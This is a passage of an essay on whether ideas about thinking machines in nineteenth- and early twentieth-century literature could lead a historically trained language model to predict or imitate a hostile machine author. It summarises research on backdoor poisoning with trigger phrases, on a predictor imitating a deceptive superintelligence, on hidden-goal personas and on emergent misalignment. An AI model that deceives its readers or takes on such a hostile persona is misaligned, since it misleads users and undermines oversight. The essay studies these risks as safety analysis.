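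George Eliot published her version in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator has heard of a machine for drawing correct conclusions, very likely Jevons's, and expects someone to improve it until it can find true premises as well. He imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled workers out of a job first and the cleverest people last, and humanity fades away. Butler suspected Eliot of copying *Erewhon*, but according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, she could easily have reached the same ideas alone.

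Eliot adds the idea of language without a conscious speaker. Her machines act in ways as delicate and complicated as human speech, and she imagines them holding "mute discussions" on an empty planet. This is quite close to the idea of a machine that produces text, but nobody is left to read it, so it can't mislead anyone.

The same year, the *New York Sun* printed "The Ablest Man in the World", a story by Edward Page Mitchell, one of its journalists. An American doctor discovers that Baron Savitch, a brilliant rising statesman, has clockwork in his head. Savitch had a severe intellectual disability until an inventor replaced his brain with a reasoning machine descended from Babbage's. Nobody else suspects anything. The doctor, alarmed at what such a mind might do with power, gets him drunk and removes the mechanism. Savitch talks, reasons and outdoes everyone he meets, and he presumably writes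 state papers too, though Mitchell doesn't show any. Of the nineteenth-century stories here, this one gives readers the best reason to wonder whether a machine wrote an ordinary document. The *Sun* published it without Mitchell's name, and nobody collected his stories in a book until 1973, so a corpus of old text could include it only if it contained newspapers.

In Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's French novel *The Future Eve* (1886), a fictional Thomas Edison builds an android called Hadaly for Lord Ewald, who loves a woman for her beauty but can't stand her mind. Hadaly's conversation comes from golden phonographs, which hold words that Edison commissioned from great poets, novelists and philosophers. Ewald objects, as Descartes would have, that recorded sentences can't fit whatever he happens to say. Edison replies that they will, because most conversation is so predictable, and that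 Ewald will supply the meaning himself. One evening Ewald mistakes Hadaly for the woman he loves and is delighted by how much she has improved, until Hadaly tells him who she is.

Villiers's android, Hadaly, talks by replaying what human authors wrote, and it fools a man who knows that it exists. But Villiers seems to have doubted that the recordings were enough. Liberman points out at Language Log that Hadaly also has the spirit of Edison's mystical assistant, Sowana. A reader can therefore attribute the apt replies to the supernatural, as with the brazen heads.

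In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), an inventor named Moxon argues that machines think. His example is a climbing plant that reaches for a stake, which he uses much as Butler had used his potato. That night the narrator sees Moxon playing chess against an automaton. Moxon wins, and the automaton strangles him. It never speaks, and the narrator isn't entirely sure afterwards of what he saw, but it seems to have a temper and wishes of its own.

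### How rare a conversing machine was

Liberman searched literature for the first automaton that could converse. He expected to find plenty from the past four or five centuries but found hardly any. He rated Olimpia only a "might be" because she does little but sigh. Hadaly can hold a conversation, but he considered her a weaker candidate because of the spirit. His next candidate was a clockwork man from 1907, who is also questionable because he lives in a fairyland with a talking hen. If he is excluded too, the next candidate dates from about 1938.

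This was a blog post, not a systematic survey, and his standard was strict. A commenter reminded him of the talking Turk in Hoffmann's "Automata". He doesn't mention Savitch, who has a machine for a brain but a human body, or Shelley's creature, who talks better than any of them but isn't a machine. Adding these would make a list of perhaps half a dozen, each an imperfect example. Real talking machines aren't much better examples. Joseph Faber's Euphonia, exhibited in the 1840s, could pronounce sentences, but an operator played it from a keyboard.

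By 1899, the printed record covered the six features very unevenly. Self-moving machines were a familiar idea, and calculating machines existed. Jevons had built one that reasoned within narrow limits. Butler and Eliot had described at length how machines might displace humanity. Counts over whole corpora are needed to show how often such passages occur, but a large English corpus from the period would almost certainly contain the ideas.

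Machines with aims of their own are much scarcer, and Bierce's chess player is one of the few clear cases. Clark's Eureka is a machine that writes passable text, but it has no aims. None of these works contains a machine that writes in order to deceive its readers, which is the combination that worries Hubinger and colleagues. The nearest cases are Savitch, who hides what he is, and Shelley's creature, who uses a stolen portrait to deceive. A model trained only on old text would have to combine these elements itself to arrive at the idea of a deceptive machine author.

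### What 1900 to 1930 adds

Liberman's clockwork man is Tik-Tok, from L. Frank Baum's children's book *Ozma of Oz* (1907). He has separate springs for thought, speech and action, and each can run down without the others. According to the printed card that comes with him, he "Thinks, Speaks, Acts, and Does Everything but Live". He explains that a king who beat his servants to death couldn't kill him, because he was never alive. Baum thus told young children plainly that thinking and talking don't require life. Tik-Tok is also a loyal servant with no ambitions, much like Hephaestus's handmaidens.

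Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for drudgery. Riskin notes that Čapek's robots are not really machines, since their makers grow them in vats. A commenter at Language Log adds that workers spin the nerves on bobbins and assemble the bodies from parts. The robots do humanity's work, then rise up and kill everyone but one man. Čapek turned the takeover that Butler had expected to happen slowly, through convenience, into a deliberate massacre by workers who hate their masters. The play reached English readers by 1923, so a corpus that ends in 1930 would include the word and probably much discussion of it.

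The robots in *R.U.R.* also write a political text, a printed leaflet in which they declare humanity their enemy and order robots everywhere to kill people. They write it for their own ends, which neither the Eureka nor Hadaly's phonographs could do. But they address it to other robots and state exactly what they intend.

In *Metropolis*, Thea von Harbou's novel and Fritz Lang's 1927 film of it, a robot deceives a city's workers because powerful men want it to. An inventor gives it the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust, and its speeches incite them to a disastrous riot. One of Liberman's commenters thinks this is probably the first android to impersonate a human effectively, though Hadaly and Savitch are earlier candidates. Another points out that the robot in the film comes alive only after the inventor connects it to the real Maria.

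In lukeprog's timeline, which he calls incomplete, the first machine that hides its powers until it can turn on people is a computer program that fakes its own death in the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*. A corpus ending in 1930 would include robots that publish their plans and a robot that lies in person, but no machine that lies in writing, so a model trained on it would have to invent that idea itself.

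## How often old texts treat machines as alive or thinking

A famous book shows that an idea was in print by a certain date, but not how often the idea appears in the many thousands of books a language model might be trained on. Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues (2020) partly measured this for nineteenth-century Britain in *Living Machines*. They looked for atypical animacy, the presentation of a machine as living or feeling, and counted a machine as animate if the sentence described it as having traits of living things, skills that only people have, or feelings, emotions or a soul.

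### Choosing and labelling the sentences

The sentences came from about 48,200 volumes that the British Library had digitised, containing about 4.9 billion tokens. To decide which words meant machines, the researchers trained software that places words close together if writers use them in similar contexts. From the words near "machine", they picked 19 by hand, including "engine", "locomotive", "boiler" and "dynamo". "Automaton" isn't on the list, so a story about a clockwork woman would count only if it also used one of the listed words.

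Most sentences in the books treat machines as ordinary objects, so a random sample would have contained few interesting cases. The researchers therefore scored sentences for animacy with several methods and took a fixed number from each of four score bands. They labelled 201 of the 593 sentences in the final dataset (34%) as animate. That percentage does not measure how common such sentences are in the books, because the sampling deliberately favoured unusual ones.

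Even experts found the labelling hard. In a first trial with 100 sentences, six annotators saw each sentence with the word "machine" hidden and chose whether "human", "horse" or "machine" fitted best. They chose "machine" only 62% of the time, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When they saw the whole sentence and rated how alive the machine seemed, agreement rose only to 0.43. Often one annotator rated a machine definitely alive and another rated it definitely lifeless.

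Figurative language caused much of the disagreement among annotators. One sentence reads, "Our servants, like mere machines, move on their mercenary track without feeling." Some annotators thought the comparison made the servants lifeless. Others imagined a half-human automaton, which made the machine seem alive. The researchers eventually wrote guidelines that count such sentences as animate but lacking "humanness", a second label for machines that seem sentient and capable of human emotions. With the guidelines, five experts reached an agreement of 0.74 on animacy and 0.50 on humanness. They gave the humanness label to 81 of the 201 animate sentences.

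### Hiding the machine

The automatic method works on the same principle as the first trial. It hides the machine word and uses a language model called BERT to suggest words for the gap. Unlike the other models covered here, BERT uses the text on both sides of a gap, not just the text before it. A dictionary database then shows whether each suggested word, in the sense that fits the sentence, names a living thing. The method scores words for living things as 1 and all others as 0, then averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier words. It counts the sentence as animate if the average is above a set threshold.

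One of the test sentences, from Disraeli's *Coningsby*, is "And why should one say that the machine does not live?" With "machine" masked, BERT's top suggestions for the gap included "man", "person", "child" and "king", so the sentence scores as strongly animate.

Word use changed over the century, so the researchers also trained BERT further on the British Library's books, one period after another. For the blank in "They were told that the ___ stopped working", the version trained on books from before 1850 predicted "man", "prisoners" and "men", while the version whose training continued through books from the 1890s predicted "mercury", "machinery" and "machine". The researchers say they picked this example because it was striking. Each version began as a modern BERT and kept at least some of what it had learned from modern text, so none of them is a historical model.

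The example also shows a weakness in the method, which can mistake a machine that has simply taken over someone's job for one that a writer thought of as living. An engine that stops working isn't alive in any interesting sense, but if the workers in a model's training text are mostly human, the model will predict a word for a person in the gap.

The gap method still beat the alternatives on the nineteenth-century sentences. The researchers measured performance with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a method both for finding the right sentences and for not flagging wrong ones. Classifiers trained on labelled examples reached about 0.71. Hiding the word and also showing BERT the neighbouring sentences reached 0.77, or 0.79 with the pre-1850 version, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. On a set of folk tales, the best classifiers did better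 than the gap method, scoring about 0.95 against 0.81. The word itself usually shows whether something in a folk tale is alive, because a merchant's daughter always is, while an engine might be presented either way. The best F-score for humanness was only 0.63.

Researchers could use the same procedure to test a historical model or to filter its corpus, but the procedure's errors would carry over.

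### People who are called machines

Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, used the same 593 sentences for one of ten tests of whether modern language models can sort texts as literary scholars do. Always guessing "inanimate" would have been right for 64% of the 198 test sentences. A simple model based on word counts got 78%, and a BERT model trained on 197 examples got 84%. Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model given only a description of the task and ten examples, got 87%. With so few test sentences, the gap between BERT and Llama could easily be chance.

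Bamman and colleagues state that the animate label includes people whom a writer calls machines. They also gave GPT-4o, another general-purpose model, sentences with the labels replaced by numbers and asked it what distinguished the two groups. For the animate group, it listed comparisons between machines and people, a negative tone and a lack of technical detail. One of its examples was "a soldier is, of all descriptions of men, the most completely a machine". For the inanimate group, it listed specific types of machine and details of how they worked.

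Bamman and colleagues warn against taking such summaries at face value, but this one fits the human labels. Of the 201 sentences labelled animate, 120 were not also labelled as showing humanness, and under the guidelines annotators withheld that label where a comparison dehumanised someone. So a large share of the "living machines" in the dataset are probably people being compared to machines.

The other 81 sentences aren't much better evidence that writers believed in thinking machines. In one, a machine with its brake on "squeaked a pitiful warning", and in another, a runaway engine is "she". A third is about why "the poor crazy machine" is worth putting together again, and the machine seems to be an invalid's body. A writer who says that a machine gave a pitiful warning isn't claiming that it felt anything. Of the sentences quoted in the study, Disraeli's question comes closest to really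 suggesting that a machine is alive, though it is partly rhetorical.

*Stop Press! The Living Machine* (Wilson, 2023), a follow-up study that added newspapers, found the same pattern in ordinary vocabulary. To the researchers' surprise, "mere" was the fifth most common word modifying "machine". Writers used "mere machine" to express disdain for machines and for people who behaved like them. The insult works only if readers already assume that machines don't think or feel. That assumption probably appears far more often in a historical model's training text than Butler's argument against it. Like Descartes's first test, the assumption would lead the model to predict human authors.

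Counting what one of these classifiers flags across a whole corpus would give an unreliable frequency, because real cases are rare and false positives can outnumber them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 mentions of a machine treats it as animate, and that the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. In 100,000 mentions, it would find at most 1,000 real cases and add 9,900 false ones. To get a trustworthy frequency, people would have to check a large random sample by hand.

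Keyword searches have their own problems. In *Analysing the language of mechanisation in nineteenth-century British newspapers*, McGillivray, Pedrazzini and colleagues studied about 4.6 billion words printed between 1801 and 1920. Nearly all of the ten words used most like "machine" in the 1860s were scanning errors for "machine", which a search for the correct spelling would miss. The word's meaning also shifted gradually over the century, so a rising count might reflect new uses of the word rather than new ideas. Searches for machine words would also miss relevant passages that don't contain them, such as Butler's on the conscious potato.

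### How much of a corpus is *Erewhon*?

Another approach starts with a book that certainly contains the idea and estimates how much of a corpus it could fill. The figures below are assumptions, not counts. *Erewhon* has roughly 85,000 words, or about 113,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. A corpus might contain several editions and several scans of each, along with reviews, excerpts and later discussions. These shorter texts are assumed to average 1,000 tokens each. The estimate uses corpus sizes of 22 billion and 260 billion tokens, and Luo and colleagues' corpus, at 54 billion, falls between them.

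| Assumption | Full copies | Reviews and excerpts | Total tokens | Share of 22 billion | Share of 260 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 20 | 133,000 | 0.0006% | 0.00005% |
| Middle | 20 | 300 | 2.6 million | 0.012% | 0.001% |
| High | 100 | 1,000 | 12.3 million | 0.056% | 0.005% |

Most of the novel isn't about machines. If the machine chapters have about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, and a third of the review text is about them, the middle estimate falls to about 340,000 tokens. That is 0.0015% of the smaller corpus and 0.00013% of the larger one.

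Someone with access to a corpus could replace the assumed number of copies with a count, but the count would probably be too low. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a search for an exact sequence of tokens misses reprints with different punctuation or line breaks. Editions of old books differ in these ways, and scanning adds more differences. These differences can also hide copies from software that removes duplicates before training, so more copies may remain in the training data than the builder expects.

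### Share of the corpus or number of exposures

A very small share of a model's training text can affect what it learns, so these shares may matter even though they all look negligible. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They added documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set.

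That is close to the middle estimate for Butler's machine chapters in a corpus of the same size. The assumptions happen to make the two figures close, but a model would have to learn very different things in the two cases. A trigger phrase followed by gibberish is about as simple as an association can be, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. Butler's argument has many steps, reviewers describe it in different words, and it competes with all the text about "mere machines". The experiment shows that 0.00016% can be enough to teach a model a simple association, but not that it is enough to teach Butler's argument.

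Other evidence suggests that corpus size does matter. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, test questions and passages from old books into training data up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, models with 8 billion parameters memorised the insertions less well when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. Model size may explain part of the disagreement with Souly and colleagues, whose main comparison used larger models for larger training sets. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text after fewer copies. The two teams also measured different things, since memorisation is a matter of degree and the gibberish attack used by Souly and colleagues either clearly works or doesn't. If model size is fixed, adding more old text would probably weaken a model's memory of *Erewhon*'s wording, but it might weaken its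 grasp of the idea less.

When a text appears in training can also matter. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer retained them. A model trained on texts in order of date might therefore retain less from early texts than from late ones, unless later writers kept repeating the early ones.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that what a model learns from a set of texts depends on their share of the training data. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with web text and found that small models learned almost nothing from the biographies when their share was below a threshold. In one test, the biographies made up a fifth of the training text, and a model with 70 million parameters failed to learn them even after training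 on each about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited storage. A small model stores whatever improves its predictions most, and common patterns in web text improved them more than hundreds of thousands of unrelated birthdays and employers did. Larger models had lower thresholds. Butler's argument is one connected idea and takes up far less storage than 320,000 biographies, so its threshold should be much lower, though nobody has measured it.

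Most studies of single facts find that a model's recall improves gradually. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, and plots how well a model recalls facts against how often they appeared in its training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model will recall it. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled the frequency by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a certain company sells silver-plated bicycles. In their main experiments, a fact appeared in training up to 1,000 times in each language. Accuracy on questions about the facts started around chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further exposure helped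 less than the one before.

The middle estimate for *Erewhon* is 320 documents. Training a model on the corpus two and a half times, as Luo and colleagues did, would give it 800 exposures to these documents in total. That is close to the most that Gaber and colleagues tried, so it is probably enough for a model to learn that the Erewhonians destroyed their machines, if most of the reviews mention it. The low estimate of 21 documents probably isn't enough for reliable recall. Under every estimate, far fewer documents would mention the more specific suggestion that machines might develop speech of their own, because a short review is unlikely to repeat a few lines from one chapter.

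Reviews may still teach the idea itself better than reprints do. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares models that learned facts from one repeated statement with models that learned them from varied examples. The first group often gave answers that were roughly right but failed strict marking, and did worse on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with something else. Wei and colleagues also found that a large model could learn facts better from paraphrased biographies than from exact copies. These results suggest that a hundred scans of *Erewhon* might mostly teach a model to recite it. A smaller number of essays, parodies and sermons that restated Butler's argument could teach it to use the argument in a new setting, which matters more for safety.

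Copies in other languages may add very little. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic, each example of a fact in one language helped the model recall it in the other only about 1% as much as an example in that other language. In a larger model, the figure was about 6%. The main obstacle was that the two languages used separate tokens. French and English share many more tokens, so a French copy of *The Future Eve* should help an English-language model somewhat more than an Arabic copy would, though probably less than an English review.

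## Whether inherited ideas of artificial minds could mislead a predictor

A model could learn Butler's argument thoroughly and use it only when asked to summarise it. The argument matters for safety only if it changes the model's predictions when nobody has mentioned Butler. Most of the theory of how that might happen comes from Hubinger and colleagues.

### Why a predictor might expect a machine author

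A predictor shown part of a text has to infer what sort of author probably wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "The future of AI" and a short opening. It continued with a bland essay about jobs and misuse, which ended with a statement that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author straight after the title, before any essay, the model gave the name Sophia. They suggest that the model recognised its own essay as the kind of thing an AI writes. They also note that the model had some post-training, which might have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

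They expect the problem to grow as AI systems publish more, because any given article will be more likely to come from one. Excellent work will also become evidence of an AI author as the systems improve, just as excellent play in chess is already evidence of a computer.

The danger is that a predictor will imitate a hostile author. Suppose someone asks it for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one that quickly, so other unlikely explanations for the text have to be considered. One is that a hostile AI already exists and has published a fake solution to manipulate its readers. If the predictor assigns this explanation a higher probability, it will write its best guess at the fake, which could do harm even if the predictor is no more capable than a person. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a human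 researcher who is trying hard to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust.

A good predictor should always give some probability to the existence of a superintelligent AI, even if its training data contains no example of one, and that probability should rise when it is given work that people could hardly have done. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictors will start imitating hostile superintelligences before any exist. So a historical model isn't safe merely because its corpus contains no text by machines. But the argument doesn't establish how high the probability should be, and it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

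### Predicting the past

A prompt can lower the probability of a machine author by describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely. It could include news of a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or of a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. This has a limit, because a hostile superintelligence that already existed could have faked the news. Describing later events therefore cannot lower the probability of a machine author below the predictor's initial probability that such a machine already existed. Hubinger and colleagues call that initial figure the baseline probability and warn that it could be quite high by the time anyone has built a very powerful predictor.

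The proposal to "predict the past" is meant to lower the baseline itself. Developers would train a model only on text from before some date and ask it only about the period between then and now. The relevant probability is then the one the model would have assigned, at that earlier date, to a superintelligent machine existing. For a model with a 1900 cutoff, that probability should be close to zero.

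Hubinger and colleagues have reservations about their own proposal. It limits both the training text and the questions users can ask, and a very early cutoff might leave too little text to train a capable model. They suggest building large datasets now, so that later developers will have plenty of text from before AI systems became common. They also worry that a model with information about its own existence might treat it as a fixed fact, so that every history it predicts leads to somebody building it.

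Asking a model trained on all available text about an imaginary past could produce misleading predictions, though it would take less work than training a model only on old text. A model trained on data up to 2022 will have learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt includes news of one, the model may treat the news as fiction, or as records that a hostile superintelligence has tampered with.

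A related proposal is to keep modern text but remove everything that an AI wrote. The model would still read plenty about AI, but ideally it would learn that its training data never includes text by an AI, and so never predict any. This would keep far more of the useful text than a cutoff in 1900 would, but Hubinger and colleagues see several problems. Even a little AI text that the filter missed would contradict what the model is meant to learn. Nobody knows how to make sure that a model learns this and not something else. And a hostile AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants, which the filter would keep because people wrote it.

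An early cutoff does better on all of these counts, as long as leakage is small. Before 1900 there was no AI text to miss and no AI to manipulate anyone. The model doesn't need to learn a subtle rule about how people collected its data, because almost everything it reads implies that machines don't write. Old passages about thinking machines are the exception, and their effect depends on how much they raise the baseline.

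### Working out the odds

The comparison between a human and a machine author can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the predictor sees a text, that a machine capable of producing it exists. Let *q* be the probability that people would produce the text without such a machine. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a hostile superintelligence that knew what users would ask for could arrange for the predictor to see it, so the probability that the machine would produce the text, if it existed, is about 1. The probability that a machine is responsible is then

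*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

The values in this table are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any model.

| Probability that the machine exists (*p*) | Probability that people produce the text (*q*) | Probability of a machine author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 9% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion | about 91% |

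The middle row shows the result that the builder of a historical model hopes for. The last row has the same model but a much harder request, and the machine explanation is again the more likely one. As a rule of thumb, a machine becomes the more likely author when *q* falls below *p*.

A cutoff date lowers *p*, but it can also lower *q*. A physicist in 1900 was far less likely than one in 2020 to write a correct paper on computer chips, so a model with a 1900 cutoff may give a modern request a probability close to zero. A series of requests can also become improbable step by step. If a user feeds each answer back in as an established result and asks for the next, and people had a 1 in 100 chance of achieving each step, the chance of achieving all five steps in a series of five is 1 in 10 billion. Hubinger and colleagues warn against chaining requests like this for the same reason. Repeated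 tries are also risky, because at 9% per answer a user would get a machine-authored answer about once in every eleven tries, if the tries are independent.

Their general advice is to ask the model only for what it can do, since a more ambitious request makes it more likely to predict a machine author without improving the answer. This is reasonable, but it limits how much a historical model could help with modern problems.

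The assumption that the machine would produce the text with probability 1 fits a scheming superintelligence much better than it fits the machines in old books, such as Butler's, which don't write anything. If a predictor assigned a 1 in 1,000 chance to such machines existing, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance to one of them writing the essay if they did, the 9% in the first row would fall to about 0.01%. Old text could therefore raise *p* quite a lot without making a machine author likely, as long as it gives no reason to expect machines to write.

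The formula also leaves out other explanations, such as a hoax or a novel. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor prompted for a definitive textbook on AI safety might predict that the text is an April Fools' joke. They treat this as a practical nuisance, but it also makes a machine author less likely. If a hoax or a novel would account for a strange opening with a probability of one in a million, the 91% in the last row drops to about 0.1%. These explanations help only while the text is a title or a boast, because a hoaxer can't write a page of correct mathematics that nobody knows how to do.

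### Attribution

Old ideas could most directly mislead a predictor by making it attribute a text to a machine. In 1836, Poe treated the chess player's occasional losses as evidence of a person inside. A predictor that learned this reasoning could apply it in reverse and take perfect play, or a perfect proof, as a sign of a machine. Mitchell's story about Baron Savitch supports the same inference, since his brilliance turns out to come from clockwork. Descartes also allowed that machines might do many things better than people.

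Old texts mostly depict machines as poor at writing and conversation, though. Olimpia can only sigh, and Eureka's verses all have the same grammar and barely make sense. "Mere machine" is an insult for people who act without thought. A predictor trained on these texts would be more likely to suspect a machine behind dull, repetitive prose than behind a brilliant treatise. Even writers who believed in famous automata doubted that the machines could converse. According to The Public Domain Review's *You Are My Friend*, Naudé thought that the medieval scholar Albert the Great probably had built an automaton, but not one that could give intelligible answers. He compared it to an Egyptian statue that murmured in the sunshine because the heat forced air out through little pipes.

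Butler's warnings are also about future machines, so even a model that treated them all as fact would have no basis for attributing a letter from 1872 to a machine. It might treat a letter dated 2026 differently. His argument therefore matters more for a historical model used to forecast later events than for one that only continues documents of its own period.

Results from modern models show that learning that machines write doesn't automatically enable a model to recognise machine-written text. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, some written by people and some by AI. The models' internal activity contained information that separated the two, but their answers didn't reflect it when the researchers asked who had written a text. Several models even leaned towards the wrong answer. In addition, a feature typical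 of AI text in one collection could be typical of human text in another.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the strongest models can now tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. The clues in their explanations include typing errors, formatting and signs that the writer wasn't a native speaker. A historical model would have had no real AI text to learn such clues from, so it could judge only by whether a text seemed too good for a person. This is why the odds above depend so heavily on *q*.

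### Familiarity and belief

Most of the old machines that talk or scheme appear in stories and satires, and a model can be familiar with a story without treating it as true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by classing statements about fictional things as neither true nor false. Its examples include invented cities from novels and games, and diseases from a spoof medical guide, which a model may well recognise from its training text. If models treat Hadaly and Moxon's chess player in the same way, such characters make the idea of a thinking machine more familiar but leave *p* almost unchanged.

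But this separation isn't guaranteed. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents clearly labelled as false. When asked directly, the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still made the models believe the contents more. The labels weakened the belief mainly for the most outrageous claims. The exception was a version in which the models treated the false facts as a game of pretend and didn't absorb them.

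A novel is closer to the game of pretending, because it presents itself as fiction from the title page on. Butler's 1863 letter is closer to a false document, since it appeared in a newspaper and reads like a sincere argument until the joke becomes obvious. So the letter, though only a few pages long, might do more than *Erewhon* to make a model believe Butler's claims. The experiments in *Believe It or Not* also trained existing models on documents about chosen facts, which were much more concentrated than anything in a large historical corpus would be.

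Models also seem to learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which training data confirmed some sources' claims and contradicted others', and models then absorbed more from the sources that had been confirmed. Before 1930, nothing in the historical record confirmed the claim that machines would think, but plenty of text supported Butler's smaller claims, such as that machines were improving quickly and that people depended on them. A model might therefore treat his observations as true and his conclusion as false, which is roughly how many Victorian readers took him.

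### Persona

A model can act like a machine without attributing text to one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's account of how this could happen. In this account, the personas a model learns in pretraining include real and fictional AI systems as well as people. Post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

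On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. Afterwards, it also stated that the United States had 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s. They explain that someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training shifted the model's representation of the Assistant toward a person from that period.

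Post-training normally teaches a model that the Assistant is an AI, and Marks and colleagues think that the model then draws on the AIs in its training text. Many of these are bad examples, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the Terminator. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal that is very unlikely to have come from its post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this view, as it found that adding documents about misbehaving AI to the pretraining text made models behave worse.

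A historical model that learned it was a machine would have far fewer characters to draw on than a modern one. With a 1900 cutoff they would include Hephaestus's handmaidens, Hadaly and Moxon's chess player, and a 1930 cutoff would add Tik-Tok and the robots of *R.U.R.* The ones with the clearest aims of their own, Moxon's automaton and Čapek's robots, are killers. Any one fictional machine is a tiny part of the text about AI in a modern corpus, but in an old corpus a few violent machines might account for much of what a model learns about how machines with their own aims behave. This is the best reason to worry about old stories under the persona account, and it applies even if the model has learned that the stories are fiction, because it could still imitate their characters.

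But a builder could choose not to tell the model that it is a machine. Even modern models slip into human characters. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a character resembles the Assistant. The pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters, and models represent the finished Assistant similarly to helpful professionals. A historical model trained to answer questions would probably draw on the clerks, tutors and family doctors who appear in great numbers in old books.

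The disadvantage is that such a model would claim to be human if asked. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a real problem for AI assistants and suggest having a second model rewrite the answers to read as if they came from an AI. A notice on the screen would probably be enough for a research tool.

Modern text used in post-training can also introduce a machine character. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, describes experiments in which a model with a preference for a certain animal generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers partly acquired the preference. Filtering out visibly bad outputs might not remove traits that spread this way. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model, which a historical model trained from scratch wouldn't share with its modern teacher. Still, Luo and colleagues' effort to make answers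 out of old books looks worthwhile for safety as well as historical accuracy.

The persona account may be incomplete or wrong, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. They point out that networks starting from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, without human games to copy. Goals can therefore arise in training without a character to imitate, so a model could develop goals during heavy post-training whatever its cutoff date.

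Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute some of the main evidence for the account. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure computer code, to become hostile more generally. Marks and colleagues explain it as a shift towards a malicious persona. Li and colleagues found instead that answers were worse when questions were closer to the harmful examples in the base model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. They conclude that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. If they are right, a few violent automata in the corpus are less likely to shape how a model behaves in general.

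### Schemers, demons and impostors

Removing every artificial being from an old corpus would still leave a great many human schemers. The machine stories contain almost no deception carried out in writing, but it is common in other old texts. The villain of Samuel Richardson's novel *Clarissa* (1748) intercepts the heroine's letters and forges replies. In *Les Liaisons dangereuses* (1782), two French aristocrats ruin several people, largely through letters. Real impostors also deceived people by letter. In 1866 a butcher in Australia wrote to Lady Tichborne in England claiming to be her lost son, and newspapers covered the resulting court cases for years.

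These characters may be enough to produce a harmful persona. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that strongly influences emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of the persona hypothesis in which the Assistant is a patchwork of fragments from many speakers and inherits their values. A patchwork of Victorian speakers could include a forger, a slave trader and a confidence man even if none of the speakers were machines.

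Attributing text to a human schemer is less of a problem than attributing it to a machine. Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting text by people, even very unusual people, is likely to be fairly safe. A predictor that attributes its text to a Victorian swindler may write something dishonest, but it will imitate a swindler's level of skill. If it attributes the text to a machine, it might imitate something cleverer than any person.

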